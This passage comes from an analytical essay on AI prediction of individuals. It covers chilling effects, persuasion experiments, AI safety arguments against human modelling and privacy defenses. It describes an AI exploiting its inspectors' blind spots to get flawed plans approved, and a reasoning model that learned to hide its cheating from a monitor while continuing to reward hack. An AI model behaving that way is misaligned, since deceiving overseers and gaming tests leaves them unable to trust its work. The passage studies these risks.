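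The fourth study better supports a different point, that acting on a prediction can make it accurate. The box was empty because of the AI's guess, and people behaved differently because it was empty.

The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose software flags 100 of a company's 200 employees as likely to quit, but picks them at random. In a normal year 20% of employees quit. If the manager ignores the flags, 20 of the flagged employees leave and 80 of the others stay, so the software is right about 100 people, or 50%. Now suppose she stops training the flagged employees, and 40% of them leave as a result. The software is now right about 120 people, or 60%. Flagged employees quit at twice the rate of their colleagues, and the manager will probably conclude that the software is good at spotting them. She could test this by treating some of the flagged employees normally, but she has little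 reason to try if she already trusts the software.

Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the chance of the event it predicts. A traffic forecast can do this when commuters hear it, and the office software's prediction does it because the manager acts on it, even if the employees don't know about it. The software's prediction becomes accurate because of what the company does to people, which can't happen with a mere prediction. Its accuracy therefore isn't evidence of how well the software modelled those people, and Véliz's suspicion of accurate predictors is justified here.

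### What a limit on accuracy would change

No AI predicted anything in these experiments, so making real AI systems less accurate wouldn't have changed what the participants did. They would still have left the dollar behind under a legal ban on person-level prediction that they hadn't heard about. A limit on accuracy could help people like them only by changing what they believe.

Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about a predictor follow its record, though slowly. In the fourth study, participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed near 58%, but estimates rose by about one point per round among people for whom the AI always predicted two boxes, where its accuracy was improving, and fell by slightly more than one point per round in the other group. Over months of use, an AI might gain influence over people if it was usually right and lose influence if it often guessed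 wrong. Naito and Shirado expect that systems with proven accuracy could have stronger effects than their fake one did. If so, there is a case for limiting accuracy, but these experiments didn't test it.

Telling people how accurate a predictor is would be a more direct remedy. None of the participants received this information, so it isn't clear how many would have taken one box if they had known the AI was guessing.

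### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful or harmless conduct because they believe they are watched or predicted. For example, someone might turn down a job interview because a company has forecast her loyalty. Most of the research, however, concerns surveillance. Chilling effects are hard to study because researchers have to measure what people would otherwise have done. Frederick Schauer, an early theorist of the subject, wrote in 1978 that the theory's assumptions about behavior were "most likely unprovable". Solove has pointed out that people's own claims to have been deterred prove little, since anyone can make them.

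*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used Wikipedia traffic to study whether people read less about sensitive subjects after learning of government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney tracked 48 English-language articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which matched terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Together, the articles averaged 2.78 million views a month before the leaks and 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%.

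Comparing two averages can't distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline, so Penney also fitted a regression to the 32 monthly totals from January 2012 to August 2014:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $D_t$ switches from 0 to 1 at the leaks, $P_t$ counts the months since then, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the sudden drop, and $\beta_3$ measures any change in the monthly trend. The drop was about 995,000 views, a third of the total for May 2013, and the trend didn't change significantly.

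The article on Hamas distorted these results because its traffic rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, the sudden drop was about 694,000 views, or 24%, and the trend reversed, from a gain of 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000. Penney reads this as a sign of a long-term, possibly permanent chilling effect. That conclusion depends on excluding one of the 48 articles, though there was a good reason to do so.

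The sudden drop is also smaller than it looks, because traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time. Subtracting that leaves 9 or 10 percentage points, compared with a fall of about 5% in an earlier study of Google searches on sensitive subjects. Some of the remaining drop may have had other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the leaks, had probably sent many readers to articles about terrorism, and their interest would have faded anyway. Because the surveillance could affect everyone, Penney had no true control group and used other sets of articles as an imperfect substitute.

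Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney considers this noteworthy, but it is below the midpoint, so the typical respondent leaned slightly toward reading anyway. The traffic data and the survey are compatible if a minority of readers avoided the articles and most kept reading them.

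In a later book, also called *Chilling Effects* (2025), Penney proposes a theory that explains chilling effects as conformity. If people under surveillance move toward what they think others expect of them, counting missing page views will understate the effect, because it leaves out everyone who kept reading but switched to something more respectable.

Companies watch people too. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer) argues that people censor themselves in everyday communication when they sense dataveillance, the automatic and continuous collection, storage and analysis of digital traces. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues) reports causal evidence for this from a preregistered field experiment that followed internet users over time. These effects tend to be small. They also depend on people noticing the data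 collection, so a company that collects data unnoticed has no chilling effect, however much it learns. *Triggers of a Sense of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Festic and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies what makes people notice.

### Behaving differently for a machine

People also change how they present themselves when they think an AI is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. Participants described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them than when they expected a human to.

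In one of the studies, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a 7-point scale. Those who expected no assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. Being assessed at all accounts for some of the increase, but expecting an AI rather than a human accounts for more than half of it. The differences are modest, but they could change who gets hired. If an employer accepted only applicants who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would have qualified with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

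People presented themselves as more analytical to an algorithm because of what they believed would earn a good assessment from it. Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to consider how their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, and those participants presented themselves much as they would have to a human. Others had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, and they came across as slightly less analytical than people facing a human. If a sentence or two of reflection can remove or reverse the effect, accurate information about a predictor might also change how people behave when they overestimate it. However, one-boxers' estimates of the predictor's accuracy were no higher than other people's.

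In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people behaved differently because they thought an AI was learning from them. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People who believed their answers would train an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less, even if only strangers would face the trained AI. The sacrifice was tiny, though, because participants received only 5% of their winnings from one round.

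*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same team, found that participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they came back to play again, even though they were told that their answers would no longer train anything. The researchers think a habit had formed. Three further experiments, in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), suggest that these participants were relying more on intuition than on calculation. If behavior that starts with a belief about being predicted can also become a habit, correcting the belief later may not fully restore how someone used to behave. However, nobody in these studies was training a system to predict them personally.

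### Being watched and being predicted

Most of these studies can't separate the effect of being predicted from the effect of being watched. Wikipedia readers had learned that the NSA was collecting data, and probably few of them were thinking about prediction. In the 2023 ultimatum games, everyone in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in each round, which may have made them feel observed. Even the first study by Naito and Shirado showed participants a robot whose eyes followed their cursor.

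Their second study largely removes this problem. The people who only read that an AI had predicted their choice saw no robot and had no conversation, and 45% of them took one box. This is the best evidence that believing in a prediction has its own effect. But the prediction also determined how much money was in Box B, so the participants believed that someone had acted on it. To learn whether an unused prediction would affect people, researchers would need another group, in which an AI predicts each person's choice but a coin toss determines the amount in Box B. If people in that group took both boxes as often as people with the random generator did, that would mean predictions have little effect on behavior unless they are used.

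Hiding works better against a watcher than against a predictor. Someone who doesn't want the government to know that she is curious about dirty bombs can avoid reading the article about them. If she is worried about what a company could predict, she has to guess which of her actions are revealing, and the link between curly fries and intelligence shows how hard that is. She might become cautious about everything, or decide that caution is pointless and carry on as normal. A simple experiment could test which reaction is more common by telling some users of a website that it records what they read, and telling others that it also uses the record to predict what they will do.

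### Whether a chill is a harm if nobody acts

A person who knows that companies make predictions about individuals may change her behavior, even if she never learns of one about herself and nobody ever uses it. Her knowledge of the practice causes the change, because a prediction she never learns of can't itself deter her.

American courts have been reluctant to count this as an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people argued that the mere existence of an army program for gathering data on civilians chilled their speech. The Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" is no substitute for a specific objective harm or the threat of one. Penney recounts that the court relied on that decision in 2013 to dismiss a challenge to NSA surveillance as too speculative. These rulings are about who may sue, and courts have practical reasons to turn away people whose only complaint is that a program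 makes them nervous.

On the comparative account of harm, a chilling effect can harm people by leaving them worse off than they would have been. A reader who avoids an article knows less than she would have, and an applicant who declines an interview may miss out on a job. Someone could suffer these losses without the anxiety that Calo classes as subjective harm, and even if nobody ever uses a prediction.

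It is less clear that predictions are to blame. Suppose one company secretly makes accurate predictions about its customers and never uses them, while another makes none but advertises that it knows what its customers will do next. Only the second could have a chilling effect, perhaps on thousands of people, and it would be responsible because it misled them. If that is right, chilling effects are a stronger argument against exaggerated claims about prediction than against prediction itself.

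A defender of restraint could reply that people's beliefs come partly from what companies and governments really do. The NSA kept its surveillance secret, and any chilling effect began when the surveillance was revealed. If the law let companies make any prediction they didn't use, everyone would know about the law, but nobody could check whether a particular company was obeying it. People might reasonably censor themselves even if every company complied. This is a good argument about which practices to allow, although it doesn't show that any single unused prediction harms anyone. Its strength depends on how strongly people react to predictions they think nobody will use, which the coin-toss experiment would measure. It also depends on whether the public would believe that developers were holding back. Users who are sure that a chatbot can predict them accurately will stay careful around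 it, even if its developers have trained it to predict people badly.

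## The case in AI safety for systems that do not model people

Some AI safety researchers have argued against building systems that understand people in detail. They worry that such a system would be harder to check and more dangerous if it went wrong, a concern largely separate from what anyone owes the person predicted. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out this argument as it applies to advanced AI. In the paper, a "human model" is anything in a system that represents how people think, judge or behave, such as a component that accurately predicts whether someone will approve of a plan. The term therefore covers models of people in general as well as predictions about individuals.

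### The transit plan

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine developers using an advanced AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The developers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first run it on data from made-up cities, some of them outlandish. The plans look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the developers should trust these plans depends partly on whether the AI has a model of human judgment. Without one, a plan that looks good probably is good, but an AI that has one may have found a plan that appeals to the developers more than it would help passengers.

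An AI that knows what its inspectors tend to overlook could make their approval much weaker evidence that a plan is good. Suppose an AI produces 100 plans, half of them good, and the inspectors approve 45 of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the inspectors, they might approve only 5 of the bad plans, so an approved plan has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI knows what they tend to overlook, they might approve 30 of the bad plans, and the chance falls to 60%. The inspectors work equally hard in both cases, but a good plan is nine times as likely as a bad one to be approved in the first case and only 1.5 times as likely in the second. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second AI to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

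An AI without a model of people can also end up producing plans that fool its inspectors. When inspectors reject a plan, the developers will adjust the AI until it produces one the inspectors like, and this favors plans that fool them. But developers can only try a limited number of versions, whereas an AI with a model of the inspectors can test every idea on the model first.

An AI that knows how planners think can exploit the blind spots they share. If it also knows that the inspector checking its work never reads the appendix on maintenance costs, it can exploit that too. This is a good reason to keep AI systems from predicting the people who check them, but not a reason to keep them from predicting whether a phone company's customer will leave her job.

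### Errors and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also expect developers to make mistakes. In their simplest example, a bug reverses the sign of the AI's goal, so that it pursues the opposite of what its developers intended. That might not matter much if the goal was about abstract puzzles, but if it was a detailed account of what people want, the AI would pursue what they least want. An AI that accurately represents people's values and tries to satisfy them also gives outsiders something to threaten. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that human models make the worst outcomes more likely, because those outcomes depend on information about what people value.

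They also think human models make manipulation easier. An AI that can predict people's reactions can work out which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them.

Garrabrant gave a different reason in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Researchers who inspect an AI's internal workings might learn to tell whether it is thinking about physics or people, but Garrabrant doubted they could tell whether an AI thinking about people means to help or manipulate them. If he is right, a ban on modeling people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulating them.

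### What people would give up

Shah agreed with much of this reasoning but not with the proposal, mainly because he thought an AI without human models would be much less useful. To do what people want, an AI has to select the right behavior from an enormous range of possibilities, and each bit of information about what they want halves that range. Twenty bits can pick one option out of about a million. Most useful tasks require far more bits, and an AI with that much information about what people want understands them well, even if nobody set out to build a human model.

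Developers who avoided such models would therefore fall behind those who used them. Shah thought the proposal could work only if one developer was far ahead of the rest, or if countries coordinated very closely. Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded part of this, noting that a transit system has to suit its riders and that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers.

Avoiding human models would also rule out some kinds of oversight. Several proposed safety methods have people judge how an AI reached its answer as well as the answer itself. During the conversation, Shah came to accept that this feedback teaches the AI a lot about the people who give it. But without the feedback, an AI would have to discover how to reason by something like trial and error, and people might find its reasoning alien and hard to follow. Garrabrant accepted that this was dangerous too, but he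 thought the two risks were too different in kind to compare directly and wanted researchers to study both.

Shah also doubted that an AI would stay ignorant of people. A system far more intelligent than any human might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people who control them, and it could learn quickly. Garrabrant saw only a small chance that systems without human models would be enough to get the world through the dangers of advanced AI, but he was pessimistic about the other plans too.

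### The proposal after language models

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The leading developers have since done the opposite. Language models learn by predicting what people write, and in doing so they learn a great deal about people. GPT-4, for example, guessed where Reddit users lived. Kumar and Garrabrant thought developers should decide early in a system's design whether it should model people, and developers of general-purpose AI have decided that it should.

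The original proposal still makes sense for specialized systems. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is valuable to science and needs no information about people.

For language models, only a weaker version is practical, in which developers let the model understand people in general but limit what it can learn about particular people, especially those who oversee it. The model would lose much less of its usefulness than if it could not model people at all. How much safety this would add depends on whether knowing about a particular person makes a model much better at influencing them than general knowledge of people already does.

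### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

Researchers have tested this mostly by having language models try to change people's opinions. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Some of the models had personal information about the participant, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it, their age and their party. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

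Hackenburg and colleagues found that models without personal information moved people's views by an average of 8.5 points. Using personal information added 0.43 points, or about 5%, and no way of using it added more than 1 point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence had a much larger effect, adding 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

An earlier experiment seemed to show a much larger effect. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they moved toward its position were 82% higher than in debates between people. Without the information, the odds were 21% higher, which could easily have been chance. Dividing 1.82 by 1.21 suggests that the information raised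 the odds by about 50%. But the margins of error are wide (26% to 161% for the 82% figure), so the true effect may be a good deal smaller.

Tailoring can also backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as experts recommended. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. It told some participants that it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. The most persuasive version had a neutral tone and didn't mention the person's background. But this tailoring was rather clumsy, and a manipulator would presumably hide it. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model that personalized its side of a debate did worse than a fixed written argument, but a system that combined personalization with statistics did best.

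Accuracy seems to make some difference to persuasion. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals written for readers of a particular age, sex, politics and religiosity. Appeals that matched the reader did better than generic ones in one of the two experiments, and mismatched appeals did worse in the other. The appeals targeted 24 demographic groups, so the results provide little evidence about predicting individuals.

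The best evidence that personal data helps a chatbot persuade people comes from a very small experiment. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions, and in two of them the chatbot received the measurements. Participants didn't learn about this until halfway through. They moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

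But only the chatbot that received the measurements had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It also asked fewer questions, so it may have been more persuasive just because it was more assertive. Wei and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heartbeat data.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether personal data has a larger effect over time, as people come to trust an assistant that remembers them. In the study, 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They felt closer to the model as the days passed, whether or not it had personal information about them. The information also didn't make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test at the end. People whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly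 more of its plausible suggestions, but this result came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

On the whole, personal data has added little to the persuasiveness of the models tested so far. This doesn't show that accurate prediction would add little, because the models may have made poor use of the data. None of these researchers measured how well the AI could predict the person it was talking to, and the weak results of most digital twins suggest that it couldn't do so very well.

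The models without personal data could also learn about people by talking to them. In the 2025 study, GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, perhaps partly because it could respond to what each person said. Every model in these experiments also had a general understanding of people from its training. The results are therefore evidence about the weaker proposal, to limit what models know about individuals, but they don't test Kumar and Garrabrant's original claim.

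They do suggest that the weaker proposal would leave most of AI's persuasive power intact. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. An AI can overwhelm an inspector with plausible claims without knowing anything about her in particular.

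Opinion experiments also don't measure some of what a manipulator could do with good predictions. A swindler who can tell which 100 people out of a million are likely to send money can target them without improving the sales pitch.

### Whether a model of a person could be someone

Kumar and Garrabrant's post also briefly discusses a different worry, that a detailed enough model of a human might have experiences of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". In *Superintelligence* (2014) he imagines an AI that simulates vast numbers of conscious minds to learn about human psychology, then destroys them once they are no longer useful.

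In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, warned that an AI trying to predict someone very accurately might run a model so detailed that the model is itself a person. He proposed testing models before running them. The test, which he called a nonperson predicate, returns either "definitely not a person" or "possibly a person". It can flag a harmless weather model as possibly a person, but it must never clear a model that is one. Such a test wouldn't require a full theory of consciousness, because it only has to recognize some of the models that are safe.

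If this worry is justified, computing a prediction could itself do harm. Suppose a company wants to know whether Martin will start drinking again, and simulates him in such detail that the simulated man feels craving and shame. Even if nobody read the forecast and it never affected Martin, the simulated man would still have suffered. Martin's consent wouldn't have made this acceptable, since he can't consent on behalf of the simulated man.

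The worry applies to present systems only if a computer program can have experiences, which philosophers dispute. The program would also have to make its forecast by reproducing whatever in Martin gives rise to his experiences. A regression on Facebook Likes clearly doesn't, because it only multiplies numbers and adds them up. A language model that answers as Martin would is harder to judge. It can write what a frightened man would write, but that doesn't show it has created a frightened man, since a novelist can do the same without creating one.

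The experiences would also have to come from the prediction. If a language model has experiences no matter what it writes, that is a reason to worry about running it at all, and asking it about Martin may be no worse than asking it for a recipe. Even if predicting Martin did create a new being, the prediction would have harmed that being only if it suffered, or lost something when the program stopped.

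Limiting accuracy would be a poor safeguard, because an inaccurate copy of Martin could suffer as much as an accurate one. This holds even if Aaronson is right that a nearly infallible predictor would need a copy of the person. The risk depends on how the program works, which Yudkowsky's test is meant to examine. For now, the safer method is sometimes also the more accurate one. Ahn and colleagues' regression, for example, predicted survey answers more accurately than language models did.

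## Whether a model can be trained to predict individuals less well

Developers who want a language model to understand people in general but not predict particular people can leave data out of its training, alter the model afterwards, teach it to refuse, or restrict what it sees about each user. Most of these methods make the predictions harder to get but leave the model able to make them. Methods that would remove the ability more thoroughly tend to make the model much less useful for ordinary tasks.

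### Leaving people out of the training data

Developers already keep some data about people out of training. Anthropic says in its *Model Training Notice* that its web crawler doesn't open password-protected pages and obeys websites' signals not to collect their content. The crawler still gathers public pages, and Anthropic also buys datasets and obtains others from outside organizations.

Filtering training data can remove facts about a particular person, such as where a named woman lives, but it does much less to prevent inference. A model can learn from other people's writing that mentioning a hook turn suggests someone lives in Melbourne, then apply this to a stranger whose comments were not in its training data. To prevent that, developers would have to remove information about road rules, slang and school systems, which people want the model to have for many other reasons.

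Filtering works best on a subject that developers can separate from everything else. Cyberattack material is fairly distinct, but almost everything people write reveals something about how people behave.

Withholding data is more practical for a system with one narrow purpose, such as pricing insurance. Its developers can decide which facts about a customer it receives, and, as Dawid noted, a statute could list them. Even then, some permitted facts may be proxies for a forbidden one, as liking Britney Spears was for sexual orientation.

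### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from one person's record in a dataset. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ only in Martin's record, and $M$ is a procedure, partly random, that turns a dataset into a result such as a trained model. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

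$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

and the same holds for any other pair of datasets that differ in one record. When $\varepsilon$ is small, every result is almost equally likely whatever Martin's record contains. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far any one record can change the model in each step of training, then adding random noise.

At $\varepsilon = 1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.72. Imagine a snoop who already knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 10% chance that Martin's lists him as a heavy drinker. Those are odds of 1 to 9, and studying the trained model can multiply them by at most 2.72. The snoop can therefore end up with odds of 2.72 to 9, or a probability of about 23%, but no higher. (The protection weakens quickly if Martin appears more than once. With ten records, the multiplier can reach $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, unless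 the developer counts all ten as one.)

Differential privacy is designed to preserve patterns in the population. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist and one of its inventors, gives the example of a smoker who takes part in a medical study. The study shows that smoking causes cancer, and his insurer reads it and raises his premium. The study has cost him money, but the researchers would have reached the same conclusion without him. Differential privacy allows this, since the point of the study was to learn about smokers.

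A company that predicts individuals relies on the same sort of patterns. Mühlhoff complained that one person's refusal to share her data hardly changes such a company's model. Differential privacy guarantees this. It would protect the people in the training data from anyone who tried to extract their records, but the company could still predict everyone else.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what people type into a finished model. If a man mentions a hook turn in a prompt, the clue comes from the prompt and not from anyone's training record. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes differential privacy as having limited effect against inference. Differential privacy can also reduce a model's accuracy. It did so more than any other defense that *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026)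 compares on a language model, although that model, with 70 million parameters, was tiny by current standards.

### Removing what a model has learned

Unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model forget something. Ordinary training adjusts a model so that correct answers become more probable. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, does the reverse on the examples developers want the model to forget. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* applied it to 2% of the sentences in one dataset and 2% of the documents in another. The paper's attack, which is meant to identify the texts a model learned from, remained effective against the language model.

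A model that forgot particular documents could still infer where a stranger lives. To prevent this, developers would have to run gradient ascent on examples of the inference, such as thousands of comments paired with the commenters' cities. The model might then become bad at naming the city but keep all the knowledge of cities and slang needed to infer it.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only makes them harder to retrieve. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then regained 88% of their earlier accuracy on the remaining facts, which couldn't be inferred from the ones used in retraining. An ability to infer things may well be at least as hard to remove as a set of facts, because it doesn't depend on any particular fact.

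Developers can also suppress a trait while the model is running. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can sometimes find a direction in those numbers that tracks a trait such as the user's sex. If $h$ is the list and $v$ is a direction of length 1, they can subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In a list of only two numbers, for example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Any later step that relied on the first number to distinguish men from women can no longer do so.

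Changing the model's internal picture of the user before it writes anything comes closer than the other methods to preventing a prediction from forming. But the user's words are still in the prompt, so if she asks about her maternity leave, later parts of the model can infer her sex again from the question. Suppressing the concept of maternity leave as well would leave the model unable to answer her.

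### Teaching a model to refuse

Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to train a model to refuse such requests. Developers give it examples of requests, such as "Where does the author of this post live?", paired with polite refusals, or reward it when it refuses. This can stop the model from stating a prediction, but the model keeps the ability to make one.

At present, models seldom refuse such requests. Yan and colleagues point out that guessing a writer's age or city looks harmless, unlike giving instructions for a bomb, so the request doesn't trigger a model's safety training. They devised a way for writers to trigger a refusal by adding a short string of text to the end of a post. To find the string, a program replaces a few pieces of it at random and keeps changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with a phrase such as "I cannot". It repeats this up to 10,000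 times.

On one set of synthetic comments, the string cut four open models' accuracy at inferring traits from 50–57% to 0–6.5%. Those figures count every refusal as a wrong answer, although someone who got a refusal could still guess. When Yan and colleagues replaced refusals with random guesses, accuracy was 13–18%. A string they optimized on three Llama models also worked on two newer ones that the search hadn't used. However, the search requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so they couldn't run it on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

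The string doesn't change the model itself, so if someone notices and deletes it, the same model that refused will infer about half of the traits correctly. Refusal training does change the model, but people often find prompts that get around the refusals, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove them with further training.

Another model, Qwen 2.5, tended to make the prediction even after beginning to refuse. Yan and colleagues therefore looked for strings that would make it give a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. Its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%. This protects people's secrets by making false claims about them, which isn't much better for someone whom an employer misjudges as a result.

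Punishing a model for mentioning its predictions could also make them harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalized a model when its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide the plan and kept cheating. This is only an analogy, because cheating on code isn't predicting people. Still, a chatbot penalized for writing that a user is probably pregnant might learn to omit the sentence but recommend alcohol-free wine anyway.

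### Rewriting what people post

People can also remove clues from their own text before a model reads it. Blanking out names and places isn't enough. After a Microsoft tool had done this, GPT-4 still inferred 56% of traits correctly.

Yan and colleagues built a more thorough system that works in rounds. It first lists the words to which a language model pays most attention when inferring a trait. A second model then tries to infer the trait and explains its reasoning step by step. Finally, an anonymizing model rewrites the passages that gave the writer away, and the process starts again. On synthetic comments, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68% to 24%. The effect varied a great deal between traits, as these results for Llama 2 show:

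| Trait | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

Yan and colleagues see gender as a weak point of the rewriting, because more than half of the model's guesses were still right. But if half the writers were women, random guesses would be right 50% of the time, so the rewriting would have removed nearly all of the model's ability to infer gender. The rewriting may really have failed for income, but nobody can tell without knowing the baseline.

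In other ways, the accuracy figures understate how much information remains after rewriting. In a test with GPT-3.5, the model's first guess about a rewritten comment was right 27% of the time, but its first three guesses included the right answer 56% of the time. Some of that increase is automatic, because two different guesses at a trait with two options always include the right one.

Rewriting also loses some of the meaning. A language model scored the rewritten comments between 81 and 87 out of 100 for keeping the original meaning, staying readable and not inventing details. How much loss is acceptable depends on the task, and *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) describes the choice as a risk assessment that one fixed method can't make for everybody. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes hiding only the clues that the user's purpose doesn't require. A woman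 asking about the dose of a drug may have to reveal her age, but she could hide it when asking for a recipe.

A tool that hides clues to people's private traits must be able to recognize those clues. *GRASP* (2026) describes how to train a small model to rewrite text, partly by teaching it to infer such traits as an attacker would. If developers managed to remove that ability from every new model, people would lose this defense against anyone still using an older model or an ordinary regression.

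Yan and colleagues think that responsibility often falls on users, because developers can't weaken a model's reasoning without making it less useful. This asks a lot of users, and Cofone's objection to privacy laws that expect people to protect themselves applies here too. Users also can't rewrite their friends' posts about them.

### Forgetting users between conversations

Developers have more control over what a chatbot remembers. A user model is the information an AI system holds about a particular user, in stored notes or in its internal activity. If the developer deletes the notes after each conversation, the chatbot starts the next one with almost no information about the user. This makes it worse at predicting her without changing its general knowledge, and she can turn its memory back on if she finds it useful.

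Limits on memory probably protect people's particular likes and opinions much better than their country or gender. Zaman and Garimella found most of the clues to country and gender in the first 5% of a ChatGPT history, so one long conversation might reveal them. Likes and opinions come up one at a time over months, so a chatbot that forgets old conversations would lose them first. They are also mostly what digital twins have failed to predict.

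Deleting the notes doesn't help much if the company keeps the transcripts. The company could give them to another model whenever it liked, so it would still have the power that republicans object to.

### Why ordinary help involves prediction

The main difficulty with all these methods is that people want AI systems to predict them. Suppose a pupil tells an AI tutor that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A good tutor will recognize that he is adding the top and bottom numbers separately, and will predict that he'll answer 2/9 for 1/4 + 1/5. This is a person-level prediction about a future act, and the more accurate it is, the better the tutor can choose the next exercise.

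Even following an instruction takes some guesswork about the person who gave it. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all his files. To avoid this, the assistant has to work out what he would want. OpenAI also lets users override many default rules implicitly, so the assistant must infer their wishes from context or their history.

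The strongest example, from the same document, is a hypothetical user who writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent, and want to know where to buy a rope. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model lists hardware stores. The model is supposed to notice a risk of suicide that the user hasn't mentioned, which is a very private inference. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also trained GPT-5 in October 2025 to get better at detecting signs of emotional distress. Under a general cap on accuracy, the model would miss more people in danger or alarm more people who were fine.

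Rules that protect particular groups create a similar need. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. A model can't treat teenagers differently unless it is told, or can estimate, which users are teenagers.

### Limits on third parties, traits and purposes

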